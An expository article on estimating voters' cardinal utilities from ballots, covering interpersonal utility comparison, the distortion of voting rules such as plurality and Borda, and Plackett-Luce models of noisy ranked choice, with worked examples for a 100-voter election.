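# Estimating Voters' Utilities from Ballots, Voting Histories and Straw Polls

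## What a voter's utility is and why votes do not show it

Estimating voters' utilities means working out, from votes and other evidence, how good each possible result of a vote would be for each voter. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists study this problem as part of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes or preferences into decisions. Ballots record which option (such as a candidate, party, policy or project) each person chose, or how each person ranked the options, but not how much they preferred their choice. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a lukewarm majority outvoted a minority with a great deal at stake, or whether a compromise would have served the electorate better than the winner did.

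A voter's utility function assigns each option a number that represents how good that outcome is for the voter. Voter i's utility for option a is usually written u_i(a), and if voter i prefers a to b, then u_i(a) is larger than u_i(b). These numbers are latent, meaning that researchers do not observe them directly but infer them from data such as ballots.

A voter's utilities need not measure self-interest. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow let each person order the possible states of society by whatever standard that person thinks relevant, so a believer in equality might order them by how evenly they spread income. He acknowledged that many people would want to discount preferences about matters that are none of the voter's business. But he argued that a landowner's dislike of factory smoke on their own land is formally no different from a distaste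 for the religion of people on another continent, and that deciding which should count is a value judgment. Utilities estimated from votes mix both kinds of preference.

### Order and strength

Ordinal information about a voter's preferences gives only the voter's ranking of the options. Cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) likewise writes that an ordinal utility function permits comparisons only of one person's utility levels, while a cardinal one also permits comparisons of that person's utility differences.

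Suppose that 55 of 100 voters rank three options A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. By convention, each voter's best option has the value 1 and the worst has the value 0, a normalisation that fixes each voter's scale. The only unknowns are then the value that the 55 put on B and the value that the 45 put on C. If the 55 value B at 0.9, they think it nearly as good as A. If they value it at 0.1, they think it hardly better than C. They rank the options A, B, C in both cases, so a ballot that asks only for a ranking doesn't show the difference.

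Whether a statement such as "B is nearly as good as A" means anything that one could check is a fair question, and von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, gave economists their standard answer. They looked at choices between lotteries, meaning gambles that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose that a person's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions:

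- The person can rank any two lotteries.
- The rankings never run in a circle.
- For any outcome that lies between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as having the middle one for certain.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the person's preference between them.

Then there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

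For one of the 55, this means a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the voter is indifferent when p equals the utility of B. Someone who values B at 0.9 will give up a sure B only for a better than 90 per cent chance of A, while someone who values it at 0.1 will do so for any chance above 10 per cent. Harsanyi gives a version that compares any two gaps in utility and needs only even odds. The gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d exactly when the person prefers a coin toss between a and d to a coin toss between b and c. For the 55, the gap from A to B is therefore larger than the gap from B to C if they prefer a coin toss between A and C to a sure B. A voter who values B at 0.1 would take the coin toss, but one who values it at 0.9 would not.

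The utilities this procedure produces have no natural zero or unit. If a voter's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, multiplying each by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 14 and 5. A coin toss between A and C now has an expected utility of 10 against 14 for B, where before it had 0.5 against 0.9, so the voter still chooses B. The same holds for any other lottery, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which expected utility is higher. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both scales. The ratio between gaps in utility also stays the same. The gap from A to B is one ninth of the gap from B to C both before and after the change.

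A standing objection to using these numbers as measures of strength of preference is that they also reflect attitudes to gambling. A voter who dislikes gambling will tend to choose a sure B over a gamble, and so will seem to value B highly for a reason that has little to do with B. Harsanyi reports that Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls rejected such utilities in ethics because they held that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance, an argument he did not accept. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* also takes a narrow view, treating the numbers as cardinal only with respect to lotteries. In practice, a method that measures gaps through gambles will overstate how much cautious voters like their middle options.

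### Adding up voters

Social welfare, in the sense used from here on, is the sum of all voters' utilities for an option. The sum makes sense only if every voter's utility is in the same unit, and the lotteries do not supply one. They fix each voter's numbers up to a multiplier and a constant, and the multiplier can differ from voter to voter. So the sum needs one further ingredient, a calibration constant c_i, which puts voter i's utilities on a scale shared with the others:

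W(a) = c_1 u_1(a) + c_2 u_2(a) + … + c_n u_n(a)

Adding up voters' utilities does not require a natural zero, because adding 5 to all of one voter's utilities raises every option's total by 5 and leaves their order unchanged. Harsanyi therefore separates two kinds of comparison between people. Someone who adds up utilities has to compare differences (does this voter gain more from a switch to B than that voter loses?) but never has to say which voter is better off. Harsanyi observes that most everyday comparisons are also comparisons of differences, as when a person with a spare concert ticket wonders which friend would enjoy the concert most.

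With every calibration constant set to 1, the 100 voters give these totals in two cases:

| | Value of B to the 55 | Value of C to the 45 | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Welfare of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55 | 94.5 | 22.5 |
| Case two | 0.1 | 0.9 | 55 | 50.5 | 40.5 |

In case one, B gets 49.5 from the 55 voters who rank A first and 45 from the voters who rank B first, which makes B by far the best option. In case two, the 55 give B only 5.5, and A comes out ahead. The ballots are identical in both cases, with A holding a majority of first places.

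The constants also affect which candidate is best. Suppose that, in case two, the outcome matters somewhat more to the 45 than to the 55, so that their constant is 1.2 instead of 1. B's total rises to 59.5, and A, still at 55, is no longer best. Case one is less sensitive to the constants, because the 55 would need a constant more than eight times as large as that of the 45 before A caught up with B. Whether the constants exist at all has long been disputed. How to estimate them, and how much errors in them matter, are questions for a later stage of the work.

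### The quarrel over comparing people

The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, attacked the common argument that moving money from rich to poor raises total utility because an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Robbins replied that this conclusion does not follow from anything economists can observe. If two economists disagree about whether a person prefers n to m, they can ask, or they can watch what the person chooses. If they disagree about whether one person gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than another gets from £2,000, asking both people settles nothing, since each may claim to be the more satisfied. He added that a blood test would not settle it either, because it would measure their blood and not their satisfaction. He objected to presenting people's equal capacity for satisfaction as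 a scientific finding, though he did not object to assuming it, and thought that societies which assume otherwise are unstable. In a later comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he called the practical implications of the disagreement "very slender".

Arrow built the same exclusion into the foundations of social choice theory. He assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare, so that an ordering describes a person's tastes completely. He then asked for a rule that turns any set of individual orderings over three or more options into a consistent social ordering. The rule should never lower an option's rank because its support has risen, and should rank any two options using only how people rank those two. Arrow proved that every such rule is either dictatorial, so that one person's preferences always prevail, or imposed, so that for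 some pair of options society can never rank a particular one above the other, whatever people want. He restated the result as a consequence of the exclusion, saying that if comparisons of utility between people are ruled out, only imposed or dictatorial methods remain.

Amartya Sen drew the opposite conclusion, that orderings are too thin a basis for judging social welfare. He replaced each person's ordering with a numerical welfare function and then asked which statements about the numbers should count as meaningful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Sen proved that cardinal information alone does not escape Arrow's result, because the impossibility still holds if each person's numbers can be rescaled independently of everyone else's. Once the units are comparable between people, some rules meet Arrow's conditions, including adding up utilities.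 So even someone who had measured the gaps in every voter's utilities perfectly would still need a way to compare them between voters. The encyclopedia entry adds that a voting rule may reasonably leave out strength of preference, since voters often can give only a ranking, but that leaving it out is harder to defend when a planner wants to know which outcome is better for people.

Harsanyi begins his defence of interpersonal comparisons by noting that everybody makes them. He argues that genes, upbringing and experience explain why people's tastes differ. In principle, then, one function gives anyone's utility from a position, given that person's characteristics. Nobody knows that function, and any guess at it will sometimes be badly wrong, especially for people from a very different background. Harsanyi thinks this makes the comparisons fallible but not meaningless. He concedes some hard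 cases, such as whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim, but thinks that few public decisions depend on them.

Economists still disagree about whether utilities can be compared between people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues for such comparisons while granting that many of his colleagues reject them, and Lehtinen, in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory*, defends them for voting in particular. Robbins and Harsanyi differ less than they seem to. Robbins allows the comparison as an openly stated convention, and Harsanyi accepts that any actual comparison rests on an imperfect personal estimate. On either view, the constants c_i are an assumption that other people can inspect and dispute. Setting every voter's best option to 1 and worst to 0 is one such assumption. It is not neutral, because it treats a voter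 who would be content with almost any result as having as much at stake as a voter whose livelihood depends on the vote.

### Why a vote falls short

A researcher who accepts a convention for the constants still has to estimate each voter's u_i. Votes alone are not enough to do this, and the reasons call for different remedies.

A ballot with one cross on it records a favourite, and a ranked ballot records an order. Neither records the size of the difference between utilities such as 0.9 and 0.1. This would be true even if every voter were perfectly informed, careful and honest. Polling more people of the same kind would not help, because a million voters split like the 100 would produce 550,000 ballots of one sort and 450,000 of the other in both cases.

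Votes may also be noisy. People misread ballots, change their minds from one week to the next, or have no settled view. According to *Utility Theory* (1988), mathematical psychologists developed probabilistic theories of choice to model this kind of variability and vagueness. Noise can change who leads in a close vote. If six of the 55 voters who prefer A put B above A by mistake, B leads by 51 first places to 49. But voters are more likely to mix up two options they value almost equally than two they value very differently, so the pattern of mistakes holds some information about the gaps in utility. Models of noisy choice are designed to extract it.

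A vote may also be insincere. A sincere voter votes for their favourite, or ranks the options in their true order. A strategic voter considers which votes could decide the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the American presidential election of 2000, in which some supporters of Ralph Nader, who had little chance of winning, voted for Al Gore to help him beat George W. Bush. Someone who took those votes at face value would wrongly conclude that these voters liked Gore best. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no ordinary voting rule prevents this. If at least three options can win and the rule always names a single winner, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter will sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The theorem shows only that voters can have an incentive to misreport, and they often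 lack the information to act on it.

Suppose the 100 voters use the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Honest ballots give B 145 points, A 110 and C 45, so B wins. If the 55 who prefer A pretend to rank C above B, the totals become A 110, C 100 and B 90, and A wins. A researcher who read those ballots as honest would conclude that 55 people consider B the worst option, although in case one they value it at 0.9.

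Statisticians and economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it exactly, and partially identified if unlimited data would only bound it. If voters are sincere and careful, ballots identify the share of the electorate that holds each ranking, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. Under the normalisation, the value of B to the 55 is only partially identified, because the same ballots show that it lies between 0 and 1 and can never narrow that range. How much welfare a group can lose by deciding on such bounds depends on the voting rule. A voter's choices between lotteries would identify the value of B to that voter, if those choices obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. None of the voter's choices, between lotteries or at the ballot box, would identify the calibration constant, because the voter would make the same choices whatever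 its value.

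## What the ballots alone can settle

The first step in estimating voters' utilities is to work out which utilities could have produced the ballots. Sometimes the same option is best under all of them, and the group can choose it without learning anything more. More often the best option depends on which utilities are the true ones, and it is then useful to work out how much utility the group could lose by choosing wrongly. We assume for now that voters are sincere and make no mistakes, so every ballot fits the utilities of the person who cast it.

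### What each kind of ballot rules out

A single-choice ballot for A rules out every utility function that puts another option above A, but leaves the order of the other options open. On an approval ballot, voters mark as many options as they like. This separates the options above a cutoff from those below it, but each voter chooses their own cutoff, which nobody else knows. The organisers can instead set the cutoff, for instance by asking voters to mark every option that is at least halfway from their worst to their best. Computer scientists call this threshold approval. A ranked ballot gives the whole order, and a score ballot, on which voters give each option a number, also records the gaps between options, up to rounding.

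For one of the 55 voters who rank A, B, C, with the best option at 1 and the worst at 0, the differences look like this:

| Ballot | What the voter might submit | What follows about the value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | A | Between 0 and 1 |
| Approval, voter's own cutoff | A and B | Between 0 and 1, with C worth 0 |
| Approval, cutoff at 0.5 | A only | Below 0.5 |
| Ranking | A, B, C | Between 0 and 1, with C worth 0 |
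| Scores from 0 to 10 | 10, 9, 0 | Between 0.85 and 0.95 |

Score ballots still leave the calibration constants unknown, since one voter's 7 may stand for a stronger preference than another's 9. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (2012), Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues work from rankings rather than scores because people find it much easier to compare options than to put numbers on them.

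*Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) illustrates how much a ballot leaves out with the example of Mars rovers that must agree on one of a million plans. Each rover values every plan on a scale from one to a million. A rover would need about 20 million bits to send all its values, but only 20 to name its favourite.

### When the gaps decide the result

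Let b be the average value that the 55 put on B, and c the average value that the other 45, who rank B, C, A, put on C. Then

W(A) = 55

W(B) = 55b + 45

W(C) = 45c

The rankings rule out C, because its welfare cannot exceed 45 and B's cannot fall below 45. The choice between A and B depends on b. B has the higher welfare exactly when 55b + 45 is more than 55, which means when b exceeds 10/55, or about 0.18. Of the two cases described earlier, B has the higher welfare when b is 0.9, and A does when b is 0.1.

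A group that has to decide without knowing b can compare the worst outcomes. If it chooses A, the worst case is b = 1, where B's welfare is 100 and A's is 55, a ratio of 1.82. If it chooses B, the worst case is b = 0, where A's welfare is 55 and B's is 45, a ratio of 1.22. B is therefore the safer choice, although A has a majority of first places. The group can do slightly better by drawing lots. If it chooses A with a probability of 29% and B with 71%, the better option's welfare is at most 1.15 times the expected welfare, whatever b is.

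The safer candidate is not necessarily the one more likely to be best. Someone with good reason to think that A's supporters detest B should choose A. The worst-case comparison helps only when no such evidence is available.

The kind of ballot also changes which option looks safer. Single-choice ballots from the same people would show 55 votes for A and 45 for B but no second choices, so the 45 might like A almost as much as B. Choosing B could then lose a factor of 100/45, or 2.22, in total utility, while choosing A would still lose a factor of at most 1.82, so A looks safer. With rankings, B looks safer because they show that the 45 put A last.

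Threshold approval could settle whether B beats A. With the cutoff at 0.5, if more than 20 of the 55 mark B, then B's total is above 45 + 10 and B beats A whatever the exact values. If none of them marks B, b could be anywhere below 0.5, so the question stays open. A cutoff at 0.18 would be better, since the question would be settled if all 55 marked B or if none did.

### Distortion

Computer scientists have turned this comparison into a general measure of voting rules. Take a rule f that looks at a set of ballots σ and chooses the option f(σ). Its distortion on those ballots is

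dist(f, σ) = the maximum, over all utilities consistent with σ, of [highest welfare of any option ÷ welfare of f(σ)]

The distortion of the rule, dist(f), is the largest value of dist(f, σ) over all possible sets of ballots. A rule with a distortion of 1 would always find the best option. The factors 1.82 and 1.22 are distortions on one set of ballots.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006. According to Caragiannis and Procaccia, Procaccia and Rosenschein began with impossibility results and then assumed a very restricted form of utility function. Even under that assumption, most well-known rules had a distortion proportional to the number of options. Some restriction is necessary, because otherwise one voter's stakes could outweigh everyone else's. Boutilier and colleagues used a milder one, requiring that each voter's utilities be non-negative and sum to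 1, so all voters have the same total to spread over the options. Much later work uses the same convention.

Results about distortion usually describe how it grows with the number of options, m. "Order m²" means that, for large m, the distortion grows in proportion to m².

Plurality, which elects the option with the most first places, has a distortion of at most m² when each voter's utilities sum to 1. With n voters and m options, the winner has at least n/m first places. Each of those voters has a utility of at least 1/m for the winner, because a voter's favourite cannot be worth less than the average option. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m². No option can have a welfare above n, so the ratio of the best option's welfare to the winner's is at most m².

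No deterministic rule, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, can improve on order m². Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) illustrate why in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*. In their example, m − 2 of the options each come first for an equal share of the voters, and the other two, P and Q, each come second for half the voters. If a rule elects P or Q, the voters may care only about their first choices, so the winner is worth nothing to anyone. If it elects one of the others, that option's few supporters may be indifferent between all the options, while half the electorate values P or Q as highly as their own favourite. With ten options and n voters, the winner's welfare could be n/80 while another option's is n/4, which is 20 times as high.

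Borda does much worse by this standard, because its distortion has no upper limit. Suppose that 50 voters rank four options W, X, Y, Z and another 50 rank them Z, X, Y, W. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, X wins with 200 points, against 150 each for W and Z and 100 for Y. Nobody ranks X first, so if all the voters care only about their favourites, X has a welfare of zero and W has 50. The ratio is then infinite, even though most people would call X a sensible compromise.

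### Lotteries, distances and late arrivals

A rule that picks the winner by lottery, with probabilities that depend on the ballots, has much lower distortion, because no single choice of utilities can make every outcome of the lottery bad. Boutilier and colleagues proved that its distortion must still grow at least in proportion to √m. If the voters form √m equal groups, each with a different favourite, any lottery gives at least one of those favourites a chance of 1/√m or less. If that favourite's supporters value no other option, and all the other voters are indifferent between all the options, the favourite has a welfare of at least n/√m. The lottery's expected welfare is at most about 3n/m, so the ratio is at least √m/3.

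They also gave a simple rule that comes close to this limit. Half the time it picks an option uniformly at random, and the other half it picks with probability proportional to a score of 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, designed the first rule whose distortion is of order √m exactly, and proved that the same order holds when every voter's utilities are scaled to give the best option 1 and the worst 0. Their method borrows from methods for electing representative committees. A rule that gives little weight to the favourites of a large group risks a heavy loss when that group cares a great deal and everyone else is indifferent. Few electorates would accept a lottery, but the probabilities can also serve as shares of a budget.

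Ballots that carry more information reduce the loss further. Ebadian and colleagues cite a result that, in choosing projects within a budget, threshold approval ballots lower the distortion from order √m · log m to order log² m, a large reduction when m, the number of projects, is large. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) applies the same measure to elections for committees of a fixed size, with cutoffs that the organisers set before anyone votes.

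Distortion also falls sharply when the utilities have a spatial structure. Suppose that voters and options occupy positions on one or more policy scales, and that a voter's disutility from an option is the distance between them. The aim is then to minimise the total distance from the voters to the chosen option. With two options, the majority winner's total is at most three times the loser's. To see why, let n be the number of voters and D the distance between the winner w and the loser x. Everyone who prefers w is at least D/2 from x, and these voters are at least half the electorate, so the total for x is at least nD/4. Switching from x to w adds no distance for voters who prefer w and at most D for each of the others, so it adds at most nD/2, which is at most twice the total for x.

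A tie between two options shows that 3 is also the least that any deterministic rule can achieve. Half the voters may stand at one option and the other half midway between the two. If the rule picks the option where nobody stands, the total cost is three times what it could have been. The same limit holds with more than two options. Anshelevich and colleagues trace the progress towards a rule that reaches it, from a guarantee of 5 in 2015, for the rule that elects the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, to 4.236 in 2019 and 3 in 2020.

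All these bounds assume that every option is on the ballot from the start. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) studies options that arrive one at a time, as when a panel interviews candidates in turn. After each arrival, the group either keeps its current choice or replaces it, and it can never go back to an option it has rejected. When each voter's utilities sum to 1, the distortion of a deterministic rule grows with the number of voters as well as the number of options. With 64 voters and 8 options, it is at least 338, whereas plurality's distortion is at most 64 when all 8 options are on the ballot from the start. In the paper's construction, each new option takes half of the current choice's remaining first places, until the group is left with an option that only one voter ranks first.

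Lotteries avoid most of this penalty. It is also small when preferences are modelled as distances. With three options, the best guarantee then rises from 3 to √13, about 3.6. An organiser can avoid the problem by collecting rankings of all the options before discarding any.

### How much the answer depends on the scale

Growth rates are of little help to a group with three options and a set of ballots. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) show in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* how to compute the exact distortion of any choice on given ballots when each voter's utilities sum to 1. They prove that there is always a worst case in which each voter values one or more of their top options equally and the rest at zero. With three options, this leaves only three patterns to check for each voter: 1 on the favourite, 1/2 on each of the top two, or 1/3 on each option.

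For the 100 voters, the worst case for choosing A is that the 55 are indifferent between all three options while the 45 care only about B. A's welfare is then 55/3, or 18.3, and B's is 63.3, which is 3.45 times as high. The worst case for choosing B is that the 45 are indifferent and the 55 care only about A. B's welfare is then 15 and A's is 70, which is 4.67 times as high, so A is now the safer choice for the same ballots.

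A is also the better choice in the worst case under the distance model. In the worst case for choosing A, the 55 stand midway between A and B and the 45 stand at B, so the voters' total distance to A is 2.64 times their total distance to B. In the worst case for choosing B, the 55 stand at A and the 45 stand midway, and the total distance to B is 3.44 times the total distance to A.

| Assumption about utilities | Worst case if the group chooses A | Worst case if it chooses B | Safer choice |
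|---|---|---|---|
| Best option 1, worst option 0 | 1.82 | 1.22 | B |
| Utilities sum to 1 | 3.45 | 4.67 | A |
| Costs are distances | 2.64 | 3.44 | A |

The reversal comes from how each convention treats indifferent voters. When everyone's best option is worth 1 and worst is worth 0, nobody can be indifferent, and the 45 always count for 45 points in favour of B over A. When each voter's utilities sum to 1, an indifferent voter gives a third to each option and has no effect on the comparison, and all 45 might be indifferent. The rankings are not enough to determine which convention fits the voters better, so anyone who reports a worst-case factor should state the convention and check whether the recommendation stays the same under a different one.

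Ebadian and colleagues also find that the exact distortion figures for small elections are much lower than the general bounds. Among deterministic rules that award points by position, the best they found for three options is plurality, with a distortion of 5.5, compared with a general bound of 9. For five options, the lowest distortion they found is about 11.4, compared with a bound of 25. If the rule instead draws the winner with probabilities proportional to points, the best figures are 1.87 for three options and 2.47 for five.

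The same paper gives a faster method for finding the best lottery on a given set of ballots. In most of the tests with 60 options and 1,000 voters where the earlier method had not finished after three hours, the new one finished in under 150 seconds. For the 100 voters, the best lottery gives A about a 53% chance and B the rest, which lowers the worst case to about 1.6.

### Is the worst case the right test?

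Many researchers think that distortion is too pessimistic. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, point out that it favours plurality, which ignores everything below first place, over Borda and head-to-head comparisons, and that these counterintuitive results have limited its influence on practical voting systems. They show that the order reverses if voters' rankings contain some random noise. The bad cases also require a remarkable coincidence in which the winner's supporters hardly care while the supporters of some other option care intensely.

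An alternative is to average over the utilities that fit the ballots. Boutilier and colleagues suppose that each voter draws a utility for each option independently from the same probability distribution. The rule with the highest expected welfare then scores each option on each ballot by the average utility of an option ranked in that place. If there are three options and the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the scores for first, second and third place are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. These scores are equally spaced, so the rule is the same as Borda, which has unbounded distortion. For the 100 voters, the expected welfare is 52.5 for A, 61.25 for B and 36.25 for C.

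In practice nobody knows the distribution of utilities. Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, looked for a voting rule that works reasonably well whatever the distribution. They judge rules by expected distortion, which they define as the chosen option's welfare divided by the best option's. This is the inverse of the usual ratio, so 1 is perfect. They average the ratio over utilities but still consider the worst possible set of ballots. Ballots become public after an election and utilities never do, so critics can attack a rule for doing badly on the ballots actually cast.

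With two options, majority rule is optimal for every distribution of utilities. A voter's preferred option has the higher expected utility, so the option with more votes has the higher expected total. For more options, one proposed rule is binomial voting. Its points come from a model in which each voter tosses a fair coin for each option and values it at 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The voter's k-th choice is then worth 1 if there are at least k heads, and it receives points in proportion to the probability of that. For three options the points are 7, 4 and 1, which are evenly spaced, so the rule picks the same winner as Borda. The 100 voters would give B 535 points, A 430 and C 235. For four options the points are 15, 11, 5 and 1, so the gap between second and third place is larger than the other two.

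If the utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their median is ν, binomial voting achieves at least ν/2 of the highest expected welfare any rule could achieve. With many voters or many options, nearly the same guarantee holds for expected distortion. The guarantee is weak, since a median of 0.5 ensures only a quarter of the best expected welfare, but it holds without knowledge of the distribution beyond its range.

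Averaging depends on assumptions too. Supporters of one party often share the same opinion of its rivals, so the 55 may all think B nearly worthless, as in case two, but such agreement would be very unlikely if each voter's utilities were drawn independently. Rare but intense preferences cause a different problem. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) considers voters who value almost every option at 0. Each voter has a tiny chance of valuing any given option at 1, so small that on average there is only one such case in the whole electorate. Everyone else ranks the options at random, which hides the ballot of the one person who cares. The average distortion of every rule is then of order m, the same order as picking an option at random. If utilities are instead spread uniformly over a range, even a random pick has an average distortion of at most 2. When only a few people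 have much at stake, a better way of counting rankings cannot find them, but the paper shows that asking each voter for the value of a single option can.

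## Fitting a model of noisy choice to ballots

The calculations so far have treated each ballot as an exact record of the voter's order of preference. A random utility model instead assumes that a voter chooses the option with the highest utility plus a random error. Because voters tend to mix up options they value almost equally, researchers can use how often people choose each option to estimate how far apart the utilities are.

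Louis Thurstone proposed a model of noisy choice in 1927, with normally distributed errors. Duncan Luce gave it a simpler formula in 1959, Robin Plackett extended Luce's formula to rankings in 1975, and Daniel McFadden made such models a standard tool of economics. Gormley and Murphy (2007) apply the ranking version to ranked ballots in *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate*, and report that it began as a way to analyse the order in which horses finish a race.

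### From utilities to ballots

Suppose that voter i perceives each option a as worth u_i(a) + ε, with a separate random error ε for each option. The mathematics is simplest if the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side:

Probability that ε is at most x = exp(−e^(−βx))

The size of a typical error is proportional to 1/β, so a higher β means less noise.

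Let d be the voter's utility for A minus the utility for B, and let x be the error on A. The voter chooses A if the error on B is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−β(x + d))). To average over all values of x, write t = e^(−βx). Under the Gumbel distribution t has the density e^(−t), and the probability becomes exp(−t·e^(−βd)). Therefore

P(A over B) = ∫ e^(−t) · e^(−t·e^(−βd)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

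This is the logistic curve. An indifferent voter chooses A half the time. With β = 5, a gap of 0.1 raises the probability to 62%, and a gap of 0.9 raises it to 99%.

With more than two options, the probability that a voter puts an option first is its strength, s = e^(βu), divided by the total strength of all the options. The Plackett-Luce model assumes that voters fill in a ranked ballot from the top, making a fresh choice of this kind among the options that remain:

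P(A, B, C) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + s_C) × s_B / (s_B + s_C)

In this model, a voter's random mistakes can carry information about how strongly the voter prefers one option to another. Suppose one of the 55 voters whose order is A, B, C values A at 1 and C at 0, and β is 5. The voter submits the ranking A, B, C about 61% of the time whether B is worth 0.9 or 0.1. If B is worth 0.9, the voter submits B, A, C 37% of the time and hardly ever confuses B with C. If B is worth 0.1, the common mistake is A, C, B, also 37% of the time. A researcher who could watch this voter rank the options many times would see which pair the voter mixes up and could learn the value of B, which a single ranking without mistakes doesn't reveal.

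### Finding the best fit

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the strengths that make the observed ballots most probable. Gormley and Murphy give an iterative procedure for ranked ballots, which in its simplest form runs as follows:

1. Give every option the same strength, and scale the strengths so that they sum to 1. Only their ratios affect the probabilities.
2. For each option, count how many times a voter picked it while at least one other option was still available.
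3. Go through every pick for which that option was available, and add up 1 ÷ (total strength of the options available at that pick).
4. Divide the count by this sum to get the option's new strength, and rescale so that the strengths sum to 1 again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the strengths stop changing. Their logarithms are the estimated utilities, in units of the noise.

Two options need no iteration. If 73 of 100 voters choose A and 27 choose B, the logarithm of the likelihood is 73 ln P + 27 ln(1 − P), which is highest at P = 0.73. Setting the logistic formula equal to 0.73 gives

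βd = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0.99

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.44 with a sample of 100 voters, and narrows to about 0.04 either side of the estimate with 10,000.

### Scale and noise

The estimate of 0.99 is the product of β and the utility gap, and more ballots cannot separate the two. If β is 9.9, the gap is 0.1 and the voters hardly mind who wins. If β is 1.1, the gap is 0.9. Both combinations produce a 73% vote for A, because halving every utility and doubling β does not change any choice probability.

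This problem is worst in comparisons between groups. Suppose a researcher fits the model separately to party members and to other voters, and finds a gap of 2 for the members and 1 for the others. The members may care twice as much, or they may care equally and make errors half as large because they follow politics closely. Attributing the difference to strength of feeling assumes that the noise is the same size in both groups, which is an assumption about their calibration constants.

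Ratios of utility gaps are safer because β cancels out. If a voter with fixed utilities chooses A over B 62.2% of the time and B over C 98.9% of the time, the gaps are 0.5 and 4.5 noise units. On a scale from C at 0 to A at 1, B is then worth 4.5/5, or 0.9. Noisy choices therefore identify the relative sizes of the gaps, which a ranking does not, provided that the assumed shape of the noise is right. With Thurstone's normal errors, the same percentages put B at 0.88. The difference is small here, but both figures depend on the distribution the researcher assumes for errors that nobody observes.

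### Noise or disagreement?

A more serious difficulty is that the estimate of 0.99 assumes that all 100 voters have the same utilities and differ only in their errors. The same 73% would arise if 73 voters preferred A, 27 preferred B and nobody made a mistake. The 0.99 would then measure only how lopsided the vote was. If each of the 73 preferred A by 0.1 and each of the 27 preferred B by 0.9, B's total advantage would be 24.3, more than three times A's 7.3.

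Asking each voter twice distinguishes the two situations. If all voters are identical and noisy, every voter chooses A with probability 0.73 each time, so the chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. Firm voters always give the same answer twice.

Most electorates will fall in between, and the repeat rate can be used to estimate where. A voter who chooses A with probability q repeats an answer with probability q² + (1 − q)². For a 73–27 split, the average of this over the electorate is 0.61 plus twice the variance of q. If 90% of people repeat their answer, the variance is about 0.147, out of a maximum of 0.197. About three quarters of the variation in the votes would then come from differences between people, and a quarter from noise.

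The test assumes that the two answers are independent. People who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it and look firmer than they are, while those who learn something between the two answers will look noisier. The test also requires linking two answers from the same person, which a secret ballot prevents, so it should be run in a straw poll. It doesn't measure how strongly the firm voters feel. Even if someone gives the same answer ten times in a row, we can conclude only that the gap is probably more than about one noise unit.

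*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites experiments from the 1960s onwards in which people often chose differently when they faced the same options again. This evidence rules out treating all voters as firm in their choices, but it doesn't justify treating them as identical.

Ranked ballots give some warning of the problem even when each voter votes only once. Fitting a single Plackett-Luce model to the 55 ballots for A, B, C and the 45 for B, C, A gives strengths of 0.27 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.16 for C. The estimated utilities, rescaled, are 1 for B, 0.41 for A and 0 for C. They average over two groups of voters, and no voter ranked the candidates in that order. The model also predicts that 27 voters in 100 put A first and 16 put C first, when the real numbers are 55 and none.

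### Separating voters into blocs

One remedy is a mixture model, which assumes that the electorate consists of several blocs, each with its own candidate strengths. The probability of a ballot is then the average of its probabilities under the blocs, weighted by bloc size. Fitting starts from provisional sizes and strengths and alternates between two steps. The researcher first calculates how likely each ballot is to have come from each bloc, then re-estimates each bloc's size and strengths, counting each ballot in proportion to its probability of belonging to that bloc. The researcher repeats both steps until the likelihood stops rising.

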